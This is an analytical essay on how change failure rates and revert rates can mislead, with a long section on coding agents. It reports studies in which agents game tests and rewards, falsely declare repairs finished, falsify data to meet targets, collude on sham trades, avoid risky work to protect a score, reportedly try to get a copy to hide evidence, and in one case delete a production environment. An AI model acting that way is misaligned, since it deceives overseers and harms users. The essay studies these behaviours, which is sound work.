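Studies that also measure what users experience are more informative, because deployments affect those measures less directly. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) describes research on the Firefox browser, which moved to a rapid release cycle in 2011. It reports that the shorter cycles didn't bring significantly more bugs, and developers fixed bugs faster, but users ran into bugs sooner after starting the program. Users didn't necessarily get the fixes sooner, either. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) cites a study of 72,114 Firefox issue reports in which fixes took longer to get into a release after the switch.

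Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016) found that deploying many small updates at Facebook and the currency-trading firm OANDA did not reduce productivity or quality, even as both firms' engineering teams and code grew. Some of the researchers worked at the two companies. Rossi, Savor and Stumm (2016) studied Facebook's mobile apps as the company moved its Android releases away from an eight-week cycle. According to a secondhand summary on BestHub, the number of critical issues stayed roughly constant, while less serious issues grew in line with the number of changes. Critical issues per change therefore fell, but users still encountered about as many critical issues. That may be a good result for a company shipping far more code, but the rate alone would suggest that users had fewer serious problems.

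Harvey also reports that DORA's speed and stability metrics are correlated for most teams, and takes this as evidence that teams needn't trade one for the other. Some of that correlation could be arithmetic, because the number of deployments is the numerator of deployment frequency and the denominator of change failure rate. More deployments therefore improve both metrics even if nothing else changes.

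### Telling small batches from padding

DORA recommends planning small batches with the INVEST checklist, under which each batch should be independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable. DORA offers it only as a planning aid, but three of the criteria are also useful for examining a suspicious run of deployments. A reviewer can ask whether the team could have released each part without the others (independent), whether it does anything for anyone (valuable), and whether somebody could check that it works (testable).

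"Valuable" is the hardest of these to apply, because DORA also recommends dark launching, which means deploying new code before customers can see it. The shop might deploy parts of a new checkout over three weeks and switch it on at the end. Each deployment looks like padding because customers get nothing from it until then, but it lets the engineers test the code in the live system. Dark launches also make the failure rate look better, because code that nobody uses rarely causes an incident. If the checkout fails when the shop switches it on, there is no new deployment to count as a failure.

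Deployments that change no code can also have a purpose, such as installing a new security certificate. A reviewer would want to know why the team made them, and whether it was already making them before anyone monitored the failure rate.

The results of splitting changes are better evidence than the deployments themselves, and recovery time is probably the most useful result to check. When a deployment with five changes fails, engineers have five possible causes to investigate, and a rollback removes four changes that may be fine. With one change per deployment, they know where to start. Suppose the shop makes four deployments a week, 18.5% of them fail, and each failure takes an hour to fix. That causes about 44 minutes of disruption a week. If it moves to 20 deployments with a 4% failure rate and recovers in 20 minutes, disruption falls to 16 minutes. If recovery still takes an hour, disruption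 rises to 48 minutes despite the lower failure rate.

Failures per week should fall if smaller changes lead to better reviews and tests. If the chance of a fault dropped from 4% to 3%, the shop would have 0.6 failed deployments a week instead of 0.8. But a team can split its work sensibly and see no fall, because splitting alone slightly raises the number of failed deployments. Padding becomes a more plausible explanation for a lower failure rate when failures, recovery time and harm to customers all stay the same and the extra deployments contain little or nothing.

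Harvey advises teams to choose several metrics that are in tension, so that pursuing one alone makes another worse. Deployment frequency and change failure rate don't provide that tension against padding, which improves both. A manager who demands several deployments a day and a low failure rate gives the team two reasons to pad. How often teams pad in response is unknown.

### What should failures be divided by?

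Every denominator has its own weakness:

| Failures divided by | How the figure can improve without better software |
|---|---|
| Deployments | The team splits releases, redeploys the same version or repairs one fault with several hotfixes |
| Merged changes | Developers cut up pull requests or submit trivial edits separately |
| Lines changed | Somebody reformats old files or adds automatically generated code |
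| Weeks | The team bundles its changes or deploys less |
| Customer orders | A seasonal sale brings in more orders |

Dividing by weeks gives failure intensity, which is connected to the change failure rate by a simple identity:

change failure rate = failure intensity ÷ deployments per week.

In the padding example, the rate falls from 0.80/20 to 0.80/40, but failure intensity stays the same because the number of failures hasn't changed. A team could still lower its failure intensity by bundling changes. If the shop releases all 20 changes in one weekly deployment, it has only 0.56 failed deployments a week, the lowest figure in the first table. But more than half of its deployments fail, and after each failure the team has to search 20 changes for the cause. Failure intensity also rises when a team does more work, so it is a poor way to compare a team of five with a team of 50.

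Alenezi pairs failure intensity with planned deployment frequency, the number of deployments per week excluding unplanned repairs. If the shop makes 20 planned deployments and four hotfixes in a week, its deployment frequency is 24 and its planned deployment frequency is 20. Excluding repairs keeps a team from looking faster because it has more to repair. A team can still pad this count, or Uplevel's, which excludes repair-only deployments, by planning empty deployments.

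Customer orders are the hardest denominator for engineers to inflate, but the numerator matters too. If orders double in December and the shop still has 0.8 failures a week, failures per order halve, although each failure may now affect twice as many people. Measuring the share of orders that went wrong avoids this problem. The shop has to work out which orders each fault affected, but for a fault like the double delivery charge, it would need that list anyway to refund people.

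Alenezi recommends publishing the numerator and denominator of every ratio, so that readers can see which of them changed. Alenezi also recommends measuring whole teams over a period, never individual developers. An individual can split her own pull requests in an afternoon without any colleague's agreement.

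## Could coding agents make these metrics less reliable?

A coding agent with an engineer's permissions can split changes, describe them and deploy repairs much faster than an engineer can, so it could also distort a failure rate faster. It may change the rate without aiming to, simply because it works differently from people. If a company trains its agents on measurements taken after release, such as whether users keep the code, the training may favour any behaviour that improves those measurements. An agent may also learn from its instructions that people will judge it by a particular metric, and act to improve the number.

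The evidence for side effects comes from a simulation and some tests of agents repairing live systems. The evidence for training comes mainly from one company's account of its own product, and the evidence for agents with a target comes from experiments in simulated workplaces. None of these sources describes an agent distorting a real team's change failure rate.

### More failures at the same failure rate

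Agents make it easier to fix a faulty change with a new patch instead of reverting it, which can lower a team's revert rate even if its code is no better. This may have happened with Codex. Change failure rate should be harder to distort because it also counts urgent patches, but Alenezi's simulation suggests that agents could distort it too.

The simulation models a team of eight developers working 40-hour weeks for a year. Developers write changes, colleagues review them, and a test suite checks each one. Changes that pass wait for the next scheduled deployment, which releases them all at once.

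Alenezi models two invented teams. The weaker team's tests catch 55% of the defects left after review, and it deploys every 16 working hours. The stronger team's tests catch 85%, and it deploys every two hours. On either team, AI can write code or act as an agent that writes tests, repairs failed builds, speeds up deployments and handles failures. In the table below, "AI code" means that AI wrote 75% of the changes, and "agents" means that agents work at 75% of their maximum intensity.

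| Team | AI use | Deployments a week | Change failure rate | Failed deployments a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 3.6 | 23.5% | 0.85 |
| Weaker | Agents | 4.8 | 16.7% | 0.81 |
| Weaker | AI code | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.64 |
| Weaker | Both | 6.2 | 28.9% | 1.78 |
| Stronger | None | 17.8 | 1.8% | 0.31 |
| Stronger | Agents | 23.3 | 1.7% | 0.41 |
| Stronger | AI code | 19.5 | 3.2% | 0.63 |
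| Stronger | Both | 27.4 | 3.1% | 0.84 |

With agents alone, the weaker team's failure rate falls by 29%, but its failed deployments per week fall by only 5%. Most of the improvement in the rate comes from deploying more often, with about seven changes per deployment instead of eleven. In the stronger team, the rate stays near 1.8% while failed deployments rise by about a third. A manager who watched only the rate would think agents had greatly helped the weaker team and made no difference to the stronger one.

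The rate is even less informative when AI already writes most of the code. In that case, adding agents lowers the weaker team's rate by 2.5 percentage points, even though the team has more failed deployments each week. Deployment frequency is also misleading. AI-written code raises the weaker team's deployments from 3.6 to 5.2 a week, but its planned deployments stay at 2.5, so the whole increase is unplanned repairs.

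### Why better tests can make masking worse

The stronger team has more failures because of masking, which means hiding a detected defect without repairing it. In the simulation, when an agent gets the build working again after a failed test, it has a 15% chance of masking each detected defect, for example by weakening the test. The masked defect then goes into production.

If the tests catch a share c of the defects left after review, agents make a share a of the repairs, and μ is the chance that an agent masks a defect, then

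share of defects that reach production = (1 − c) + c × a × μ.

The first term is what the tests miss, and the second is what they catch but agents mask. Agents also write extra tests, which raises c. With Alenezi's values, 100 defects left after review would end up as follows:

| | Weaker team, no agents | Weaker team, agents | Stronger team, no agents | Stronger team, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
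| Tests miss | 45 | 31.5 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Agents mask | 0 | 7.7 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Reach production | 45 | 39.2 | 15 | 20.6 |

In the weaker team, the agents' extra tests catch more defects than the agents mask. The stronger team's tests already caught most defects, so extra tests helped less. More of its builds also failed, which gave agents more chances to make bad repairs. By this calculation, agents increase the number of defects reaching production if they mask more than about 7% of detected defects in the stronger team, or more than about 26% in the weaker one.

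Alenezi also ran the simulation with 600 random combinations of the AI parameters. In the stronger team, agents lowered the failure rate in every run where they masked less than 5% of detected defects, in 72% of runs with masking between 10% and 15%, and in only 2.5% of runs with masking of 20% or more. Failures per week got worse at lower levels of masking, and agents reduced them in only 13% of runs with masking between 10% and 15%. So in at least 59% of runs in that range, the team's failure rate improved while its weekly failures did not.

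These percentages describe the model, and nobody has measured how often agents mask defects in the kind of delivery process it represents. Alenezi assumed the 15% masking rate and the 0% to 30% range used in the random runs, and lists the rate among the unknowns most worth measuring. The other AI parameters are also unmeasured, though related studies informed some of them.

The model also leaves out masking by people, though developers in a hurry presumably do sometimes disable a failing test. If people also masked 15% of detected defects, about 28 of the stronger team's 100 defects would reach production without agents and 24 with them, so agents would help. The effect of agents depends on how much more often they mask defects than the people they replace, which is harder to find out than the agents' rate alone.

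Alenezi recommends that agents not change or disable tests without a person's approval, and that teams track agents' fixes separately. The first rule would be a burden if agents often have good reasons to change tests, since a test can be wrong or out of date. But it would at least make someone look at a change that could hide a defect by making a failing build pass.

### Do agents' repairs last?

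Some tests of agents repairing live systems come close to measuring whether agents mask faults. An agent has to get a broken service working, and the researchers then check whether it removed the fault or only the symptoms.

In the largest study, *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks around working business applications. They planted faults in the applications and gave each agent an hour to make a repair while simulated users kept sending requests. After the agent stopped, they measured the service under fresh traffic for three minutes. They also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held. The agents couldn't see these checks.

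The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% of its attempts. Across all ten models, 1,948 of 3,000 attempts failed. In 782 of the failures, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't last through a restart or the next trigger. In 756 failures, including some of those 782, the agent said it was done while the service was still outside its healthy range. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those complete.

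Most of these failures could be honest mistakes, such as an agent not knowing that a setting will disappear on restart. Fu and colleagues used an AI model as a judge to look for deliberate exploitation, and report attempts by every model they tested, including knowingly substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting repair. But AI judges sometimes agreed poorly about which attempts were exploits, so this part of the study is much weaker than the pass rates.

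An automatic check can also accept a repair that leaves the defect in place. According to *SREGym* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark by repeatedly restarting services, which cleared the alert. Restarting is often a sensible first response because it restores service to customers. Its effect on the change failure rate depends on timing. If the shop's engineers have already recorded the failure, a temporary repair mainly makes recovery look faster than it was. If an agent restarts the service before anyone opens an incident, the deployment that caused the problem may never count as failed.

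### Training on what users keep

An agent could also learn to improve a metric it was never told about. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model to do more of what scored well. The scores for coding models usually come from tests in simulated projects, but can also come from real users.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in the post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company releases a version of the model, collects users' responses, turns them into rewards and trains the next version on them. The company checks each new version against its usual tests and can release one as often as every five hours. In a comparison conducted with users, this training made Composer's edits persist in the code 2.28% more often and cut dissatisfied follow-up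 messages by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long an edit had to persist or how uncertain these figures are.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways that the company caught. At first, the training process discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to one of its tools. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The engineers fixed this by scoring such requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

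People distort failure rates in much the same ways, by keeping failures out of the record or avoiding risky work. Composer learned to do this because training reinforced whatever raised its score. That didn't require a plan or any understanding of why the score mattered.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk in live training than in simulated training, but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. But the reward may not capture that, because most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, when a user can tell whether a button works but not whether next month's gift-card orders will be right. Code that discards errors could score particularly well on such a measure, since users have little reason to remove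 code that seems to work. The post doesn't report that Composer learned to write such code.

A rate based on users' choices can rise a lot while the underlying count barely changes. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a secondhand source, training Cursor's earlier code-completion model on user feedback led it to show 21% fewer suggestions, while the share that users accepted rose by 28%. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. This may well be an improvement, since users had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model had become much more useful.

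Training an agent on revert rates or change failure rates would be harder. At one new version every five hours, a company would release about 430 versions in 90 days. By the time it knew whether somebody had reverted a change, it would be using that result to train a very different model from the one that wrote the code. Jackson and colleagues say that training on another version's behaviour is more difficult and makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

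A company could reduce the delay by using a shorter period, or by training a second model to predict reverts from early signs. With a second model, the agent would learn to write code that the model predicts won't be reverted, which might be easier than writing code that lasts. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with less frequent feedback on complete results, so training signals may gradually come closer to the outcomes that failure rates measure.

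*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) already proposes that its benchmark's operational measures could serve as training objectives for agents that run live services. Every planted fault stays in the denominator, so an agent can't improve its score by making faults disappear before anyone measures them. But once a fault has caused a symptom check to fail, the benchmark credits the agent with a repair if the check recovers and stays healthy. An agent trained on this measure could learn to clear the symptom without fixing the cause, if that took less work.

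### Agents under pressure to meet a target

In several experiments, agents could reach their target more easily by cheating. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 invented workplace tasks. Each task had rules to follow and a key performance indicator (KPI), a number the agent was supposed to improve. One version of each task told the agent to ensure the result, and the other only described what a good result would bring.

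A panel of AI judges found, by median verdict, that the models deliberately broke the rules in 0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Nine of the 12 models broke them in at least a quarter of their runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had the most. The wording made less difference than one might expect. In 50 pairs of runs, the model broke the rules only when told to make sure of the result, and in 30 only under the softer wording.

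In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a medical trial, but only 30 patients in the database were eligible. One model decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' test results were probably data-entry errors, and changed them so that the patients qualified. An engineer who needs a low failure rate could similarly talk herself into reclassifying a doubtful outage.

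Small differences in the setting also changed how the models behaved. In two tasks that involved checking whether experimental results met a statistical threshold, the models cheated in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Because such similar tasks produced such different rates, we can't infer from either one how a model would treat a change failure rate. Li and colleagues say that their results don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

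*CoffeeBench* (2026) was a longer test in which AI agents managed six companies in a simulated coffee market, including two rival roasters. The researchers gave both roasters a revenue target higher than any model had reached without a target, and told them the board would replace them if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the rivals sell each other the same goods at absurdly high prices so that both could record the revenue. When a second copy of Astra ran the other roaster, the two made such a trade in all three 30-day runs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the rival, no such trade took place because Sonnet refused.

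In the benchmark's 90-day runs without a target, Astra never contacted its rival, so the target seems to have prompted the scheme, although three runs per pairing is a small sample. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target in legitimate ways, such as selling below cost. A company may therefore be able to prevent some of this behaviour with a short instruction, at least when it knows what to forbid and the model complies.

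There is also evidence of models cheating on software tasks when nobody threatens them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often this happens.

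The cheating was so frequent that the main result means little. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't regard either figure as a robust measurement.

METR also observed the model reasoning about how it was being evaluated, and mentions that OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that people could catch such behaviour, but says it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

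Models may also behave differently when they can tell that a task isn't real. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the company's model can sometimes tell during training that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Agents may therefore cheat less in real work than in experiments, or they may only cheat differently.

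### Is gaming a test enough to manage a failure rate?

An agent that can cheat on a test doesn't necessarily have the ability to keep a failure rate low for weeks. The two tasks make different demands:

| | Gaming a test | Managing a failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A result within minutes, and another attempt if it fails | An incident or revert weeks later, or none at all |
| Memory | One working session | Records that last between sessions, or habits from training |
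| Access | The code and its tests | Monitoring, incident labels, settings or deployments |
| Knowledge | What the test checks | Which faults customers will notice, and how the team will record them |

If an agent writes the shop's delivery code on Monday and its session ends when the change merges, it can't relabel the gift-card fault that appears on Thursday. A new session could read the incident, but unless it has access to the agent's notes or the code history, it can't identify the incident as one that counts against its own earlier work.

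Most of the experiments don't test these longer-term abilities. Li and colleagues' scenarios include no long-term memory or feedback from an organisation. Even without cheating, METR's estimate would measure how much work a model can complete, not whether it can pursue an aim over weeks.

*CoffeeBench* comes closest. In a version with a profit target, the two copies of Astra traded at inflated prices on day 7 of 30. A week later, one of them turned down real customers because filling their orders would have used up the overpriced stock and reduced the reported profit. So the model protected its profit figure over simulated weeks, at the expense of the business. But it had a record of everything it had done, controlled the transactions itself and knew the accounting rules. It also didn't have to predict anything like which bug a customer would find.

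An agent could also distort the metrics in cruder ways that need no memory or further action. If its instructions say that failed deployments count against it, it could turn down risky work, as Composer did, or write code that carries on silently after an error. One such decision could improve the failure rate for months. Training can also take the place of memory, because a model that many rounds of reward have made cautious will stay cautious even with no memory of them.

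### When agents also handle the incidents

If a coding agent also handles incidents, it may decide whether a double charge counts as an incident, how serious it is and which deployment caused it. Those decisions affect the change failure rate, and the agent can make them on the day the fault appears, with all the evidence available. It therefore doesn't need to predict or remember much to influence the rate.

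An agent may keep poor records even when it has no reason to distort them. In the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, agents ran three online services while the researchers injected about 60 faults in an hour. The system called the agent every two minutes, and a workspace kept the agent's notes. The agent had to group the alerts into incidents, name the cause and make repairs.

The best method reported a matching incident for 77.5% of the faults and correctly named the responsible service and component for 49.1%. Other methods varied widely. For Codex, running on the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, those figures were 50.2% and 13.8%. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

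Suppose 12 of a shop's 100 deployments fail, and the shop counts a failure only when its agent correctly identifies the cause. If the agent did as well as the best method, the shop would record about six failures. If it did as well as Codex on Luna, the shop would record one or two. The agent might also attribute some of the other failures to the wrong deployments. The total would then be closer to 12, but those failures would be recorded against the wrong changes.

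These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary company. About six faults were active at any moment, most lasted only a few minutes, and the test used cheap models to keep each run under $8. One agent that resolved no faults completely in the full test resolved 16.7% in shorter runs with only five faults, although those runs also differed in other ways.

As the number of faults grew, most agents mainly produced more reports. One agent went from about 4 report entries per call to more than 35, while no method averaged more than about five repair actions at any stage. Many of those entries may have been updates to the same incidents. A team would see a surge of failures if it counted entries, but would miss most failures if it counted only correctly diagnosed incidents.

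Fu and colleagues' results show that more capable models are better at repairs. They also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Even more capable models can still leave false records. If an agent reports success while the service is still failing, and the team believes it, the incident will be closed too early and the recorded recovery time will be too short. If the same fault returns the next day, someone may file it as a new incident with no link to the original deployment.

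The more serious concern is the conflict of interest that arises if a shop judges its coding agent by change failure rate and lets the same agent classify incidents, much like a team that rates its own outages. The trial-recruitment task suggests that some models would reinterpret a doubtful case to meet a target. A second agent might not be much of a check if it is a copy of the first, given how readily two copies of Astra cooperated in *CoffeeBench*. A different model might object, as Sonnet did, but two of the other three models tried in its place, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, accepted inflated trades in most runs with a revenue target.

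In a direct experiment, researchers would give agents responsibility for both deployments and incident labels, and tell half of them that they would be replaced if their failure rate was high. The researchers would then compare the incidents each group recorded with a separate list of the faults that had occurred. Tian and colleagues already keep such a list for every run, but they didn't give their agents a failure-rate target.

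## Could companies that deploy agents make them less reliable?

If a company lets a coding agent classify incidents, the agent can misclassify them to keep its own failure rate low. Managers may also want that rate to stay low, especially if they have promised that agents will double the company's output. They could mislabel failures too, but it is easier to choose which rate to publish, which changes to compare, and when a failure counts as the agent's. Companies and vendors already cite steady revert rates as evidence that faster coding hasn't harmed quality. There is no good public evidence that any of them falsified a rate to make agents look good, so the main question is how much these figures can prove.

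### More code than people can review

Many companies rely on colleagues to read a change before it merges, but agents now produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and attributes more than 80% of the increase to agents. Changes by people also roughly doubled in length, while the share that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours fell.

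*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an unnamed mid-sized business-software company in more detail. By April 2026 its developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Over the whole study, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

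Evidence from public code is less consistent. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. By mid-2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. But the rate on other pull requests also fell, to 46% of the early-2024 level. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over more code. AI-assisted pull requests were also less likely to get any human review, typically by 8 percentage points, but that gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally.

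Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the figure for people's pull requests. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

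Two smaller sources suggest that a lot of agents' code still merges unread. Amplifying (2026), which tracks agents' pull requests on public GitHub, found that 44.3% of 230 pull requests merged in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer. In July and August the figure was 54.5% of 268, although the mix of agents may have changed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. So human review has clearly declined at one company and probably at Meta, but it is unclear whether it has declined in public projects.

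When people review code less, a company needs some other sign that the code is sound. Revert and incident rates are convenient because the company already has the records.

### A mandate to double output

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the early-2025 average of 21.2. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

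Reverts and bug fixes are themselves pull requests, so a faulty change and its repair count as two towards a pull request target. But He and colleagues found several signs that developers weren't just inflating the number. Output rose when each developer started using AI and changed little when the mandate began. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces.

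The researchers also checked whether quality dropped. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. They treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other problems because the figures don't cover defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

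Their revert figure is the share of pull requests that were themselves reverts, which they identified from titles, commit prefixes and branch names. Unlike the usual revert rate, it doesn't track whether somebody later undid each change, so it can't show whether people reverted agents' changes more often than their own. The study also reports that a pull request with the company's AI label was about six percentage points less likely to be a revert of earlier code. That result concerns who wrote the reverts and doesn't show whose code they removed.

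Growth in output can also lower the revert share, as the researchers acknowledge. The company's total volume grew by roughly 9% a month on average. If each revert came a month after the change it undid, the researchers would be dividing reverts of last month's changes by this month's larger output, and the revert share would come out about 8% too low.

### Two readings of a flat revert rate

This method doesn't count forward fixes as reverts, but they should appear among the bug fixes, which grew faster than any other type of pull request. The study's model estimates that by April 2026, AI use had led each developer to open 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes.

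An invented example shows why the difference matters. A team doubles its output, and its revert rate stays at 5%:

| | Before | After, if quality held | After, if quality fell and the team patched more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty changes | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Reverted | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed forward | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Revert rate** | **5%** | **5%** | **5%** |

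Customers encounter twice as many faults even if the team's changes are as safe as before, and three times as many if quality fell. The revert rate is the same in both cases.

Fixes grew faster than reverts, so the company's figures look more like those of a team that patched more. But developers may simply have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, which adds fixes without any new faults. He et al. had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't distinguish old bugs from new ones. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes their fixes easier to recognise. Regular titles should make new features easier to recognise too. Features grew 2.1 times, so a fairer estimate may be that fixes grew about a quarter faster than features.

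The researchers also checked how often developers followed a pull request with a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened about five percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others. But new features also followed them about five points more often, so these developers were probably just busier. The test misses repairs by colleagues. It is also noisy, since a fix followed about 45% of pull requests anyway, and most of those fixes presumably repaired something else.

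The decline in human review can support either reading. If reviewers had been catching many serious faults, less review should have let more of them through and pushed reverts up, so the lack of an increase is mildly reassuring. But engineers who have read a change are probably better at recognising it later as the cause of a fault. If nobody has read it, they may patch the symptom and never find the change they should have reverted. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. Nobody has measured whether reading less code makes reverts less likely.

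### Skipping review because the revert rate is low

Meta uses these rates more directly, as evidence that some changes can safely merge before anyone reviews them. Its RADAR system screens changes with fixed rules, a model that predicts which ones will cause incidents, and an AI reviewer, and has merged more than 331,000 of them. Adams and colleagues report that changes RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

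RADAR is designed to accept only changes that look safe, so it should have low rates even if its reviews add nothing. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so their incident rate would be about one-thirteenth of the flagged group's, regardless of who reviewed them. Meta usually sets stricter thresholds, so selection could explain much of the difference. The comparison also favors RADAR more as it takes on more of the safe changes, because the changes left in the other group are riskier on average.

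To find out whether skipping human review is safe, Meta would need to compare equally risky changes with and without human review. Experts at the company did examine the incidents, and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That is useful evidence, but Meta was judging its own system.

Meta later relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say this didn't degrade safety. But they give only overall rates for everything RADAR reviewed, without comparing the periods before and after the threshold changed. If the newly eligible changes failed more often, the overall rates might not show it.

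A low revert rate is also one of the conditions for letting changes by one of Meta's agents skip human review. The agent works from runbooks, preset instructions for a particular type of change. A runbook's changes can merge without review only after 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives whoever maintains the runbook a reason to patch faulty changes instead of reverting them. Adams and colleagues don't report that anyone has done this, but they acknowledge that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that some reverts are only precautionary.

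### Who gains from a low rate?

Managers who have committed to AI have an interest in a low failure rate. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. A manager at such a company who reports more failures is also reporting that the policy has drawbacks. Since output is easy to measure and candour about failures isn't, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that rewarding output reduces candour.

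Vendors benefit when their customers believe quality hasn't fallen. Cursor's post *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) reports a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, in which companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. Their revert rate "did not significantly change", and their rate of bug fixes fell slightly. The fall in bug fixes suggests that these companies were not quietly patching more faults.

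But a change that isn't statistically significant can still be real. LeadDev, a trade publication, says the 39% figure comes from 24 organisations that used Cursor. With so few, the study could have missed a moderate rise in reverts. Schulz doesn't give the size of the change or its margin of error. LeadDev nevertheless reported that output had grown "without negatively affecting the fix rates or revert rates".

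Some companies track failure rates as a guardrail, a measure that shouldn't get worse while they pursue another goal. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* includes change fail percentage in a framework for measuring AI, alongside developers' AI use and the time it saves them. Tracking failures as well as output is better than tracking output alone, but the company that bought the tools also decides what counts as a failure.

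AI laboratories have a double interest in coding models, because they sell them and use them to write their own software. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on productivity and on how often people intervene in agents' work, but Bodkin and colleagues don't mention a revert rate or change failure rate among them. If a laboratory started publishing one, its own staff would presumably classify the failures, unless it gave that job to outsiders.

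### User error or AI error?

Amazon sells an AI coding tool, Kiro, and also decides how to classify its own outages. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of the report, *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the newspaper had four sources and that the outage mainly affected China.

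Amazon disputed this. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, an AWS spokesperson attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to a repost of the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. In this case and one other, the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

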